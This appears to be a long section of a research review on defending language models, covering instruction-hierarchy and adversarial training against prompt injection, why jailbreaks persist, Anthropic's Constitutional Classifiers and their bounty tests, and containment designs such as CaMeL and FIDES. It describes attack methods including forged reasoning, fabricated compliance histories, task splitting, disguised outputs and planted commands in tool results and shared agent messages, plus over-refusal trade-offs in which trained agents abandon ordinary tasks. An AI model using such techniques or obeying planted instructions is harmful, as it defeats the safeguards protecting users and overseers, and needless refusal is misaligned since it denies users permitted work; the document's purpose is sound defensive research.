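| Average over 16 hierarchy benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Developer against user | 83% | 95% |
| System against developer | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's static prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, including injections in tool results | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless requests that look forbidden (IH-Challenge) | 79% | 100% |
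| Harmless requests that look forbidden (TensorTrust) | 91% | 90% |
| Chat replies preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

The model also got better at applying a safety policy in its system message. With such a policy, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model remained about as helpful. These gains came from training on simple word and format rules, so the model must have learned something more general than those rules.

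Training did not improve how the model handled conflicts between system and developer messages, and people could still break the trained model. Guo and colleagues paid 127 remote workers to attack the original and trained models, with a bounty that was usually $510 for each combination of model and task type, shared among those who succeeded. Workers succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they made more attempts against the trained one (52 on average, compared with 33). The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. Each assignment was apparently one person attacking one type of task, so the share of task types that at least one person broke could be much higher than 11.7%.

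The researchers also trained an attacking model against a frozen copy of the improved model. Its success rate started low and gradually climbed.

### Training the attacker as well

OpenAI's next step, described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), was to train an attacking model against many defending models that learn at the same time. The attacker had to look for each defender's weaknesses, whereas with only one opponent it tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks.

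OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On one test of forged reasoning, GPT-5.1, which had hierarchy training but no self-play, resisted 5.2% of attacks, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. But GPT-Red wrote the attacks in this test and many of those in GPT-5.6's training, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.6 can distinguish its own reasoning from a forgery.

Results on material withheld from training are more informative. OpenAI held out some datasets, the strongest half of one set of attacks, and the whole domain of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. The training seems to carry over to new settings, though much less completely than the 95.9% suggests. All these figures come from OpenAI itself.

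The paper's excerpts of GPT-5.6's reasoning contain hints of both explanations. In one, the model dismisses an instruction as untrusted because it came from a tool. In another, it calls the inserted instructions "weird". But an excerpt doesn't show what caused the decision, and the model may have noticed both the role and the suspicious wording.

### When more attacks don't help

A larger collection of attacks may not make better training data. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal. Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the pairings and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

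The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 pairings from AgentDojo with three attacks that neither had been trained on. The strongest attack succeeded on 47.5% of the pairings against the copy trained on the larger collection and 27.5% against the other.

These rates correspond to 19 and 11 of the 40 pairings. If the two results were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 41 percentage points, so chance could explain it. Three further comparisons, which varied the model or the training method, add little evidence because the larger collection did worse in two and better in one, by one or two pairings each time. He and colleagues also chose these 40 pairings because static attacks had already worked on them against the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates apply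 to known weak spots rather than typical tasks.

Their explanation is that both attackers kept rewording a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. Both had incentives to vary their attacks, but the incentives were based on differences in wording, which an attacker can produce without changing the trick.

PIPETTE instead rewards the attacker for finding new tricks. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, and an algorithm reduces the descriptions to 32 basic strategies. The attacker then earns an extra reward of 1 − *E* only when an attack works, where *E* measures, from 0 to 1, how fully the known strategies explain the attack. A reworded old trick earns almost no extra reward. Training Qwen3-4B on these attacks, with the same reinforcement learning as before, lowered the worst result from 27.5% to 20%. Another language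 model estimates *E*, and nobody has checked its ratings against human judgments.

The full method also trains the defending model to check, before each action, whether the latest tool result tries to redirect it and whether every planned tool call serves the user's task. The model earns the main reward only if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. A further reward scores each token by how much more likely the model would be to produce it if told to ignore the injection than if told to obey it. This helps the model learn which of its words led it to follow the injection.

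The table shows the average result for five static attacks and the result for the stronger of two adaptive attackers, which had up to 248 attempts at each of the 40 pairings. SecOPD, another training method, teaches a model to act as it would without the injection.

| Model | Training against injections | Static attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
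| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 13.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 0.8% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.4% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None added | 17.7% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 0.5% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 0.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI's hierarchy training | 47.3% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | The same, plus PIPETTE | 2.2% | 10.0% | 49.5% |

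OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-20b to follow the hierarchy, yet the adaptive attacker broke 37 of the 40 pairings. PIPETTE reduced this to four. The improvement is large even for a sample this small, but the attacker was a model with only four billion parameters. It succeeded 12.5% of the time against Meta SecAlign, far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues achieved, so a stronger attacker would probably do better against PIPETTE as well.

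### What the model stops doing

Guo and colleagues repeated their training without the tasks that penalize unnecessary refusals. The average robustness score rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score on harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

With agents, the loss is often unfinished work. In experiments by He and colleagues, training Llama-3.1-8B to copy recorded correct actions on the PISmith and RL-Hammer attacks cut its completion rate on ordinary tasks from 40% to about 16%. They think such training may teach a model to stop whenever a document contains anything phrased as a command. The community garden's page tells readers to print the calendar, so an agent trained this way might stop before summarising the page. Reinforcement learning on the same attacks reduced the loss, but the model still completed only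 26–30% of tasks.

*When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training a model to respect roles gives text under a privileged tag more influence, so correct labelling by the harness becomes a security requirement. If the harness puts a supplier's email in the user role by mistake, a model that relies entirely on tags will follow any instructions in the email.

### Roles or attacks?

PIPETTE's results give some support to the idea that models memorize attacks. A model that recognized roles reliably shouldn't need to see many different attacks in training. But varied attacks could also force a model to learn about roles, since no single pattern of wording would identify all of them.

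The model may also be doing neither, because PIPETTE's second check compares a planned action with the user's task, which can expose an injection without judging where the instruction came from. This works only if the model can identify which request is the user's, so a convincing forgery of a user's message could still defeat it. One of the static attacks imitates the markers of a chat, and PIPETTE cut its success rate on Qwen3-4B from 46.2% to 1.4%. That is encouraging, but the attack was fixed in advance, so the result doesn't show whether PIPETTE would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

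A better test would keep an instruction's wording the same and change only its role. The effect of the role is then:

*D* = P(model follows the instruction | user role) − P(model follows the instruction | tool role)

For instructions that the user may give and has not delegated to the tool, *D* should be close to 1. A model that ignores tags would score 0. So would a model that refuses everything suspicious, though it would get a perfect score on a test that counted only successful attacks. IH-Challenge's tests of unnecessary refusal don't measure *D*, because they change what the higher-priority message permits but keep the lower-priority message in the same role.

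The test should include ordinary instructions that don't resemble attacks, such as a request to add a line to a summary. It should also include legitimate requests that do, such as the treasurer telling the agent to disregard its earlier notes and email her the membership list. A model that has only memorised attacks will tend to obey the ordinary instructions when they appear in a tool result and refuse the legitimate requests when they come from the user. The researchers would also need to vary where the instruction appears, since a model could otherwise score well by trusting whatever comes early. Running role probes before and after training would show whether the model's internal representation of the role had changed along with its behaviour.

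## Why do jailbreaks persist, and what do safeguard classifiers add?

Jailbreaks persist because safety training covers far fewer situations than a model can handle, and because it competes with the model's training to follow instructions and continue text. Safety training may also change little of the model's behavior beyond the first few words of a reply. Safeguard classifiers are separate models that screen inputs and outputs, so an attacker has to get past them also. In Anthropic's tests they stopped most of the jailbreaks that worked on the model alone, but attackers have since broken them too. Developers use them mainly for a few dangerous subjects, and they can't protect a model that people run on their own machines.

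### Two gaps in refusal training

Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why this training leaves room for jailbreaks.

One reason jailbreaks persist is that a model has competing objectives. An attacker can surround a harmful request with innocent-looking instructions, so that refusing would mean disobeying them or breaking off in a way that is rare in ordinary text. The model has to sacrifice one objective, which may be safety. A second reason is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from an enormous range of text, including many languages and codes, but its safety training covers a much smaller range, so it may understand a request that looks unlike anything it has learned to refuse.

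Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, and tried their best attacks on 317 more. Attacks based on the two causes succeeded on more than 96% of the requests evaluated, including all 32 from the companies' testing. To check that the instructions accompanying the requests mattered, they reversed one set of instructions and kept the requests the same. GPT-4 no longer complied with any of the requests.

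They argued that making models larger would not help, because scale doesn't remove a conflict between a model's aims and may widen the gap between what the model understands and what its safety training covers. They called for safeguards as sophisticated as the model itself.

Later work has supported this account without settling it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested whether techniques that a model resists individually can succeed in combination, and reports that the results support mismatched generalisation. But a combined attack may also put more pressure on the model's competing aims, so the test doesn't cleanly separate the two causes. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats both causes as a hypothesis and considers the reasons for these failures poorly understood. The claim about scale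 is hard to test because developers have changed training methods as well as model size.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can appear safe after learning little more than how to start a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. When the base model, which had no safety training, had to continue from the opening "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

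To see whether safety training had taken this shortcut, they compared each trained model with its base model, one token at a time, on harmful answers that another model had written. For the *k*th token, the difference is

*D*<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>v</sub> *P*<sub>trained</sub>(*v*) log [*P*<sub>trained</sub>(*v*) / *P*<sub>base</sub>(*v*)]

where the sum runs over every possible next token *v*, and both probabilities depend on the request and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. *D*<sub>k</sub> is zero when the two models make identical predictions. It was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones, in both Llama and Gemma. When the researchers started the trained models partway into a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to more than half as the supplied portion grew.

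Qi and colleagues trace this to the training examples. People seldom write an answer that starts to help and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, developers score the model's own replies, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces the bad openings it could learn to recover from. This also helps explain why attacks that exploit competing objectives are so effective. Once the model has started to comply, its language training makes it likely to continue, and its safety training has given it little practice at stopping.

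Training can at least partly fix this weakness. Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that began harmfully and then turned into refusals, which often made it more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead changed the order of the training material. Across three models, this suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies about three times as strongly in total as standard preference training. Average suppression over tokens 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's measure.

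In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that opens an assistant's turn partway through a harmful reply and read the model's activations there. Harmful and harmless replies became easier to tell apart as the reply got longer, but the difference was far clearer at the inserted marker than in the words the model had just written. Shallow refusal may therefore be partly a failure to act on information already present in the model's activations, as when agents identified an injection and followed it anyway.

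### Across generations and within a conversation

Jailbreaks persist when a new model has the same kind of weakness as the old one, even if particular attacks no longer work. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models for developers, says in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that it has jailbroken every model it has tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a UK AISI researcher describes two years of finding attacks, reporting them and helping developers fix them. Willison wondered in June 2026 whether Anthropic had ever dealt with a class of attacks that researchers published in 2023.

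A jailbreak can also persist within a single conversation, because the model's input includes its own earlier replies. If those replies include compliance with a doubtful request, complying again is a natural continuation. An invented history of compliance, as in some jailbreaks that Ye and colleagues describe, can have the same effect.

The evidence that earlier compliance makes later compliance more likely is mostly indirect. Qi and colleagues measured the tendency to carry on within a single reply, and Wei and colleagues did not let their attackers alter the message history. People testing Anthropic's classifiers often escalated gradually over several turns, which suggests that they found this useful but doesn't show how much earlier compliance raised the odds. A direct test would put the same request after a conversation in which the model complied, one in which it refused, and an unrelated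 one of equal length.

Starting a new conversation should remove this effect unless the agent saves notes. If the community garden's agent saved a note that it had once helped with a forbidden request, the note would appear in later conversations as an apparent precedent, possibly in the system region, where it might carry extra weight. But memory can also help a defender, as it did in the battles that Jain and colleagues staged. It may have helped by exposing a pattern of attempts.

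### How Constitutional Classifiers work

A classifier doesn't have to be helpful to the user, so it avoids some of the conflict that makes refusal difficult. It only has to judge the text. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built two of them, one for what goes into the model and one for what comes out:

1. The researchers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and buying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
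2. A language model without safety training writes requests in each category, along with harmless and harmful replies. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Software varies these examples by translating them, rewording them and putting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also writes new attacks.
4. The researchers add ordinary harmless material, so that the classifiers learn what to leave alone, and fine-tune two language models on the result.

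The input classifier checks the user's whole message before the model answers. The output classifier runs while the answer is appearing on the user's screen, since waiting for the end would make a chatbot feel slow. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful and stops the answer if that estimate passes a threshold. A refusal can therefore come at any point, which addresses the problem of refusals that depend on the opening words.

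Stopping an answer can't be undone, so what matters in use is the highest score so far. Training on that alone was unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would teach the classifier anything. Sharma and colleagues instead trained on a mixture:

*p*<sub>t</sub> = (1 − ω) *s*<sub>t</sub> + ω max(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>, …)

where *s*<sub>t</sub> is the score at the current token, and the maximum is taken over the scores so far. They raised ω from 0 to 1 during the first three-quarters of training, so the classifier first learned from every token and then from the highest score.

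When a new threat appears, developers can add it to the list and generate new examples. They can also correct unnecessary refusals by describing more of what is permitted.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype on Claude 3.5 Sonnet through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. They invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part over two months. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, one method that works across most forbidden requests in a domain, and could earn up to $15,000 for each report. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded the answers against a list of expected points, and an answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave.

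None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When answers had to match the unguarded model's level of detail, no report answered more than five, and the best participant answered six across all their reports combined. Many of the better scores came from exploiting the grading, for instance with very long answers that happened to cover expected points, so the system may have resisted jailbreaks better than we would conclude from the scores. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a fault in the surrounding software, which sent participants up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

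The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. Its replacement used smaller classifiers, better calibrated thresholds and a longer list of permitted content. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the success rate of jailbreak attempts fell from 86% with only Claude's own training to 4.4% with the classifiers added. The classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

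In a sample of attempts from the bounty, attacks succeeded 16% of the time on a model with no safety training, 14% with safety training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The first figure is low because many participants had altered their questions so much that even an unguarded model gave no useful answer. Still, the classifiers reduced these attackers' success rate far more than safety training did.

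Anthropic then opened a version to the public for a week. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. No one succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline. Participants had some advantages over real attackers, since an automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

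Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to explain why partial success matters less. Suppose someone needs detailed help with ten steps and has an independent 60% chance of getting it at each one. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. Assuming independence favours the defence, because a person can retry a failed step and a universal jailbreak would make all the steps succeed together, so the bounty paid for universal jailbreaks rather than single bad answers.

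### Reading the question and answer together

Further testing exposed a flaw in the output classifier, which judged an answer without seeing the question and so could miss harmful content whose meaning depended on the rest of the conversation. Disguising such content has a drawback for the attacker, because models reason less well when they have to write in a roundabout way. On a test of graduate-level science, one such attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32.3%. This difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

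Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer alongside the question. This increased the compute needed for screening by half, so they added a first check that uses less compute. Most traffic passes this check and skips the exchange classifier. The first check sends anything suspicious to the exchange classifier instead of refusing it immediately, so many false alarms are acceptable at this stage.

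In the final version, the first check is a linear probe. Like a role probe, it uses activations that the guarded model has already computed, but it detects signs of harmful content. This adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

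Training the probe raised a difficulty because each label covers a whole exchange. Two conversations might begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turn harmful later, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each token by

*w*<sub>t</sub> = exp(*z*<sub>t</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>q</sub> exp(*z*<sub>q</sub>/τ)

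where *z*<sub>t</sub> is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens, τ controls how sharply the weights differ, and the sum runs over the tokens *q* in the exchange. Tokens that look harmless count for little, so the probe can give the opening a low score without penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation counts heavily.

When the probe flags an exchange, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores it, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The table compares the four designs. A "serious flaw" is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

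| Design | Screening cost (first design = 100) | Serious flaws found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly costs less, and Anthropic puts its cost at roughly 1% of the cost of running the model. The gain in security is less certain because the counts are small. If the first and last designs were equally weak, a split of 13 to 1, or one even more favourable to the last design, would still occur about 15% of the time. The bounty rules and the guarded models also changed between tests.

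Anthropic describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, measured against the 0.38% from 2025. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their own comparison, it had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the improvement from the new design is much smaller than 87%. The 0.05% counts every refusal, including any that were justified, during a month in which the system scored real conversations without acting on them.

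Anthropic also says that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal state. This seems too confident, since the attacker's text helps produce that state, and in experiments by Ye and colleagues, changes of style alone greatly altered the readings of role probes. There is better evidence for combining a probe with an external classifier. The probe's scores agreed less with those of the small external classifier than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other, so the probe and the classifier are less likely to miss the same attack.

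No one found a universal jailbreak in the final test, which took more than 1,700 hours. But bounty results can overstate a system's robustness. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the third design either, yet experts outside it did, using automated tools and considerable effort. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that had produced universal jailbreaks for both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. UK AISI didn't specify which generation of Anthropic's system it attacked.

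Classifiers still add substantial protection. UK AISI found it much easier to jailbreak the main models than to get past their classifiers. But a classifier is also a trained model, so mismatched generalisation applies to it too. A small classifier may also fail to decode a disguised request that the larger model can, which is the imbalance Wei and colleagues warned about. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were more robust. A probe also narrows the gap, by using the guarded model's own computations.

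### What surrounds the classifiers

UK AISI's attack needed hundreds of thousands of queries, sent from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. An ordinary account that triggered so many alarms would probably have lost access. A classifier that judges each conversation separately can't detect that someone is learning from its decisions, so UK AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many conversations. Both companies have added protections against this attack.

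Developers now assume that some jailbreaks will succeed and plan accordingly. OpenAI lists three layers for its cyber safeguards: refusals learned in training, classifiers that run during use, and later detection and disruption of abusers. With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read activations. In a risk report, Anthropic lists real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response.

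In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently prevent every jailbreak. It tries to keep jailbreaks narrow or make them hard to find, and it monitors use so that it can shut down those that succeed. For this purpose, it keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days, which it says is a real drawback in its dealings with customers. Monitoring can limit how long an attack remains useful, but it can't take back an answer someone has already received.

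Restricted access is meant for people who need the dangerous capability for legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to give the most advanced cyber features of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes the general version as limited to defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws. This approach grants access based on the user's identity rather than the content of the request, so its protection depends on how well the company checks its users and how well those users protect their accounts.

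### Why only a few domains get this protection

These safeguards focus on biological and chemical weapons and on cyber attacks, where a single success could harm many people and models are now capable enough to help. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judges that the model can help with known chemical and biological weapons. It doesn't think the model has crossed the threshold for novel ones, but it thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Less capable models get lighter protection. For example, Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 cyber safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because Sonnet 5 is much weaker than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks.

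False alarms are another reason to be selective. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is a genuine attempt to get help with a weapon. A system that refuses 0.05% of traffic will refuse 50 of every 100,000 conversations, and at least 49 of those will be innocent. That may be acceptable for stopping a biological weapon, but it would be hard to justify for rude jokes. If a company ran twenty such systems for different subjects, and each refused different conversations, it would refuse 1% of all traffic.

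A narrow subject also makes it easier to write down what is forbidden. For most everyday harms, such as scams or harassment, acceptable and unacceptable requests can look almost the same, and the model's own training remains the main defence.

### Harmless parts and dual uses

A harmful project can consist of questions that are harmless on their own. Some participants in Anthropic's bounty tried to split their tasks this way. Blocking all such questions would also block students and researchers, but allowing them could help someone complete the harmful project. Monitoring an account over time may reveal the pattern, but only if enough of the work passes through that account.

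Sharma and colleagues worry most about non-experts, and designed the classifiers to stop them from getting reliable help with long technical processes. Dividing such a process into permitted questions is less useful to non-experts, because choosing the right questions and spotting mistakes in the answers takes some of the expertise they lack. This is less reassuring about skilled attackers, and a bounty with a fixed list of questions doesn't measure what someone could piece together from the answers to permitted ones.

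Dual-use requests are hard to judge even when nothing in them is disguised. A programmer who asks a model to find a security flaw may want to repair it or exploit it, and the correct answer is largely the same in both cases. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that Claude Opus 5 lets anyone look for flaws in source code but blocks the same work on compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. This rule favours defenders because developers normally have their own source code. But it is only a rough guide to intent, since attackers can read open-source code and some defenders have only the compiled version. Vetted users can apply to have such blocks lifted.

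Changing what safety classifiers flag can greatly change how often users trigger them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the model's system card, notes that the classifiers' trigger rate on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5%, with little change in measures of robustness to attack.

Companies and governments can also disagree about whether a dual-use answer is a jailbreak. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for every customer. By Anthropic's account, the government was concerned about a bypass that was essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws found this way were minor, other public models could find them too, and defenders make such requests every day. The order gave no details of the government's concern, so only Anthropic's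 account is public.

### When the user has the weights

All these layers depend on the developer running the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifiers, and the developer has no account to monitor or ban. The developer can release a safer version but can't withdraw the copies that people already have.

The only remaining safeguard is the model's own training, and users can change that too. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. After six small updates to its weights, the model answered 87.9% of harmful requests, up from 1.5%. The updates mainly changed the first few tokens of the reply, where the safety training had most of its effect. Earlier studies that Qi and colleagues cite found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, so a user may remove some of this protection by accident.

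Llama-2 dates from 2023, and deeper safety training might make the same change slower or more expensive. Qi and colleagues also designed a fine-tuning method that preserves more of the refusals by limiting changes to the opening tokens. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could impose this method on its customers. The method gives no protection against someone who holds the weights and wants the refusals gone, because that person chooses how to train the model.

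## Can system design contain an injection that fools the model?

System design can limit the damage from an injection even when the model is completely fooled. The strictest designs fix an agent's possible actions before it reads any untrusted text, so an injected command can't add new ones. An attacker can still feed the agent false information. An agent built this way also fails some ordinary tasks because it can't react freely to what it reads. Sandboxes, narrow permissions and human approval restrict the agent less, but they depend on careful configuration or on people staying alert.

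Training and filters aim to keep the model from being fooled. A developer who designs for containment assumes that some injection will succeed and limits what the model can then do. The safety of the community garden's agent then depends on whether it could carry out a planted command that the model failed to recognise.

### Planning before reading

Much of the recent work builds on CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It develops Willison's earlier idea of splitting an agent between two models, one that plans and one that reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

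1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees untrusted emails, web pages or files.
2. A reading model processes the untrusted text. It has no tools, and it returns a specific piece of information, such as a name or an address.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
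4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that takes the tool, its arguments and their tags as input and allows or denies the call.

Suppose the garden's treasurer asks the agent to send the budget to the auditor, whose address is in the notes of the last meeting. The planning model might write this program:

```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_reader("Find the auditor's email address", notes)
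budget = read_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

Suppose someone has planted a command in the notes to send the membership list to a stranger. The command may fool the reading model, but that model can't open files or send email. The command never reaches the planning model. No line of the program opens the membership list, so the list isn't sent.

The planted text can still make the reading model return the stranger's address instead of the auditor's. The program would then run as written and send the budget to the stranger. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, so the policy has to prevent it.

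One policy forbids sending files to any address taken from untrusted text. This stops the attack but also blocks the treasurer's legitimate request. Another allows the email only if the recipient is on a list of people who may read the budget. This works if someone has already listed the auditor's address, but then the agent has little need for the address in the notes. An attacker could still redirect the budget to the wrong person on the list. A third policy shows the treasurer that the address came from the notes and asks her to confirm it.

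CaMeL's basic guarantee therefore covers control flow, meaning which tools the agent calls and in what order. Untrusted text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a branch. Only the policies can protect the values passed to the tools.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of CaMeL on AgentDojo with five models. CaMeL was far more secure than defences that mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. One of CaMeL's designers is also an author of the paper.

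The researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among two to four sub-agents, added another agent to delegate the work, and ran 949 attacks on each model. They set no policies, so the results show only the effect of separating the plan from the data. The table gives the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker achieved their goal.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
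|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL made a large difference to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The GPT-5.5 result can't show whether CaMeL helps, because the model resisted every attack without it. These were fixed attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 may not withstand adaptive ones.

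Testing with fixed attacks is less misleading for CaMeL than for a filter, because CaMeL's guarantee doesn't depend on how an attacker words a command. But these tests mostly use attacks that try to add actions, which CaMeL is built to prevent. A result of zero successful attacks is much weaker evidence about attacks that falsify an address or a summary.

Every attack that got past CaMeL crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of agents to summarise information about job applicants and send it to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted command to email the information to an outside address. The first two agents handled the text safely as data. But the delegating agent put the summary inside its instruction to the notification agent, whose planning model treated it as a trusted request and added the email to its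 plan.

The extended version gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output and preserves the tags when data passes between agents. The researchers argue that this restores the guarantee for the whole group if the interpreter tracks every dependency correctly.

Putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points on 112 industrial maintenance and monitoring tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Extending CaMeL across the agents lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

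Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write the whole program before it saw any data. An ordinary agent can try something else when a search returns an unexpected result, but CaMeL can only follow the steps already in the program. In several cases, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one, and the program continued as normal.

Peters-Gill and colleagues cite work showing that CaMeL's interpreter also misses some cases where data affects a variable indirectly. Suppose a program reads private notes, then sets a variable to "yes" if they mention a dispute and "no" otherwise. Both words come from the trusted program, so a simple tracker may tag the variable as harmless, although it reveals whether the notes mention a dispute.

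*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal study of such designs, similarly finds that tags which follow data but not control flow are insufficient for some programs. CaMeL has a strict mode intended to close this gap. The study also shows that an attacker who can see the arguments of a blocked tool call may learn something about the private text behind it, whereas seeing only the tool's name is harmless.

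### Tracking who can read and write each value

Microsoft's FIDES uses information-flow control, a technique from older computer security that attaches labels to data and restricts where labelled data can go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data a label for confidentiality, which can list the people who may read it, and one for integrity, which can list the people who might have written it. When the agent combines two values, *x* and *y*, the labels combine as follows:

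readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

writers(*xy*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

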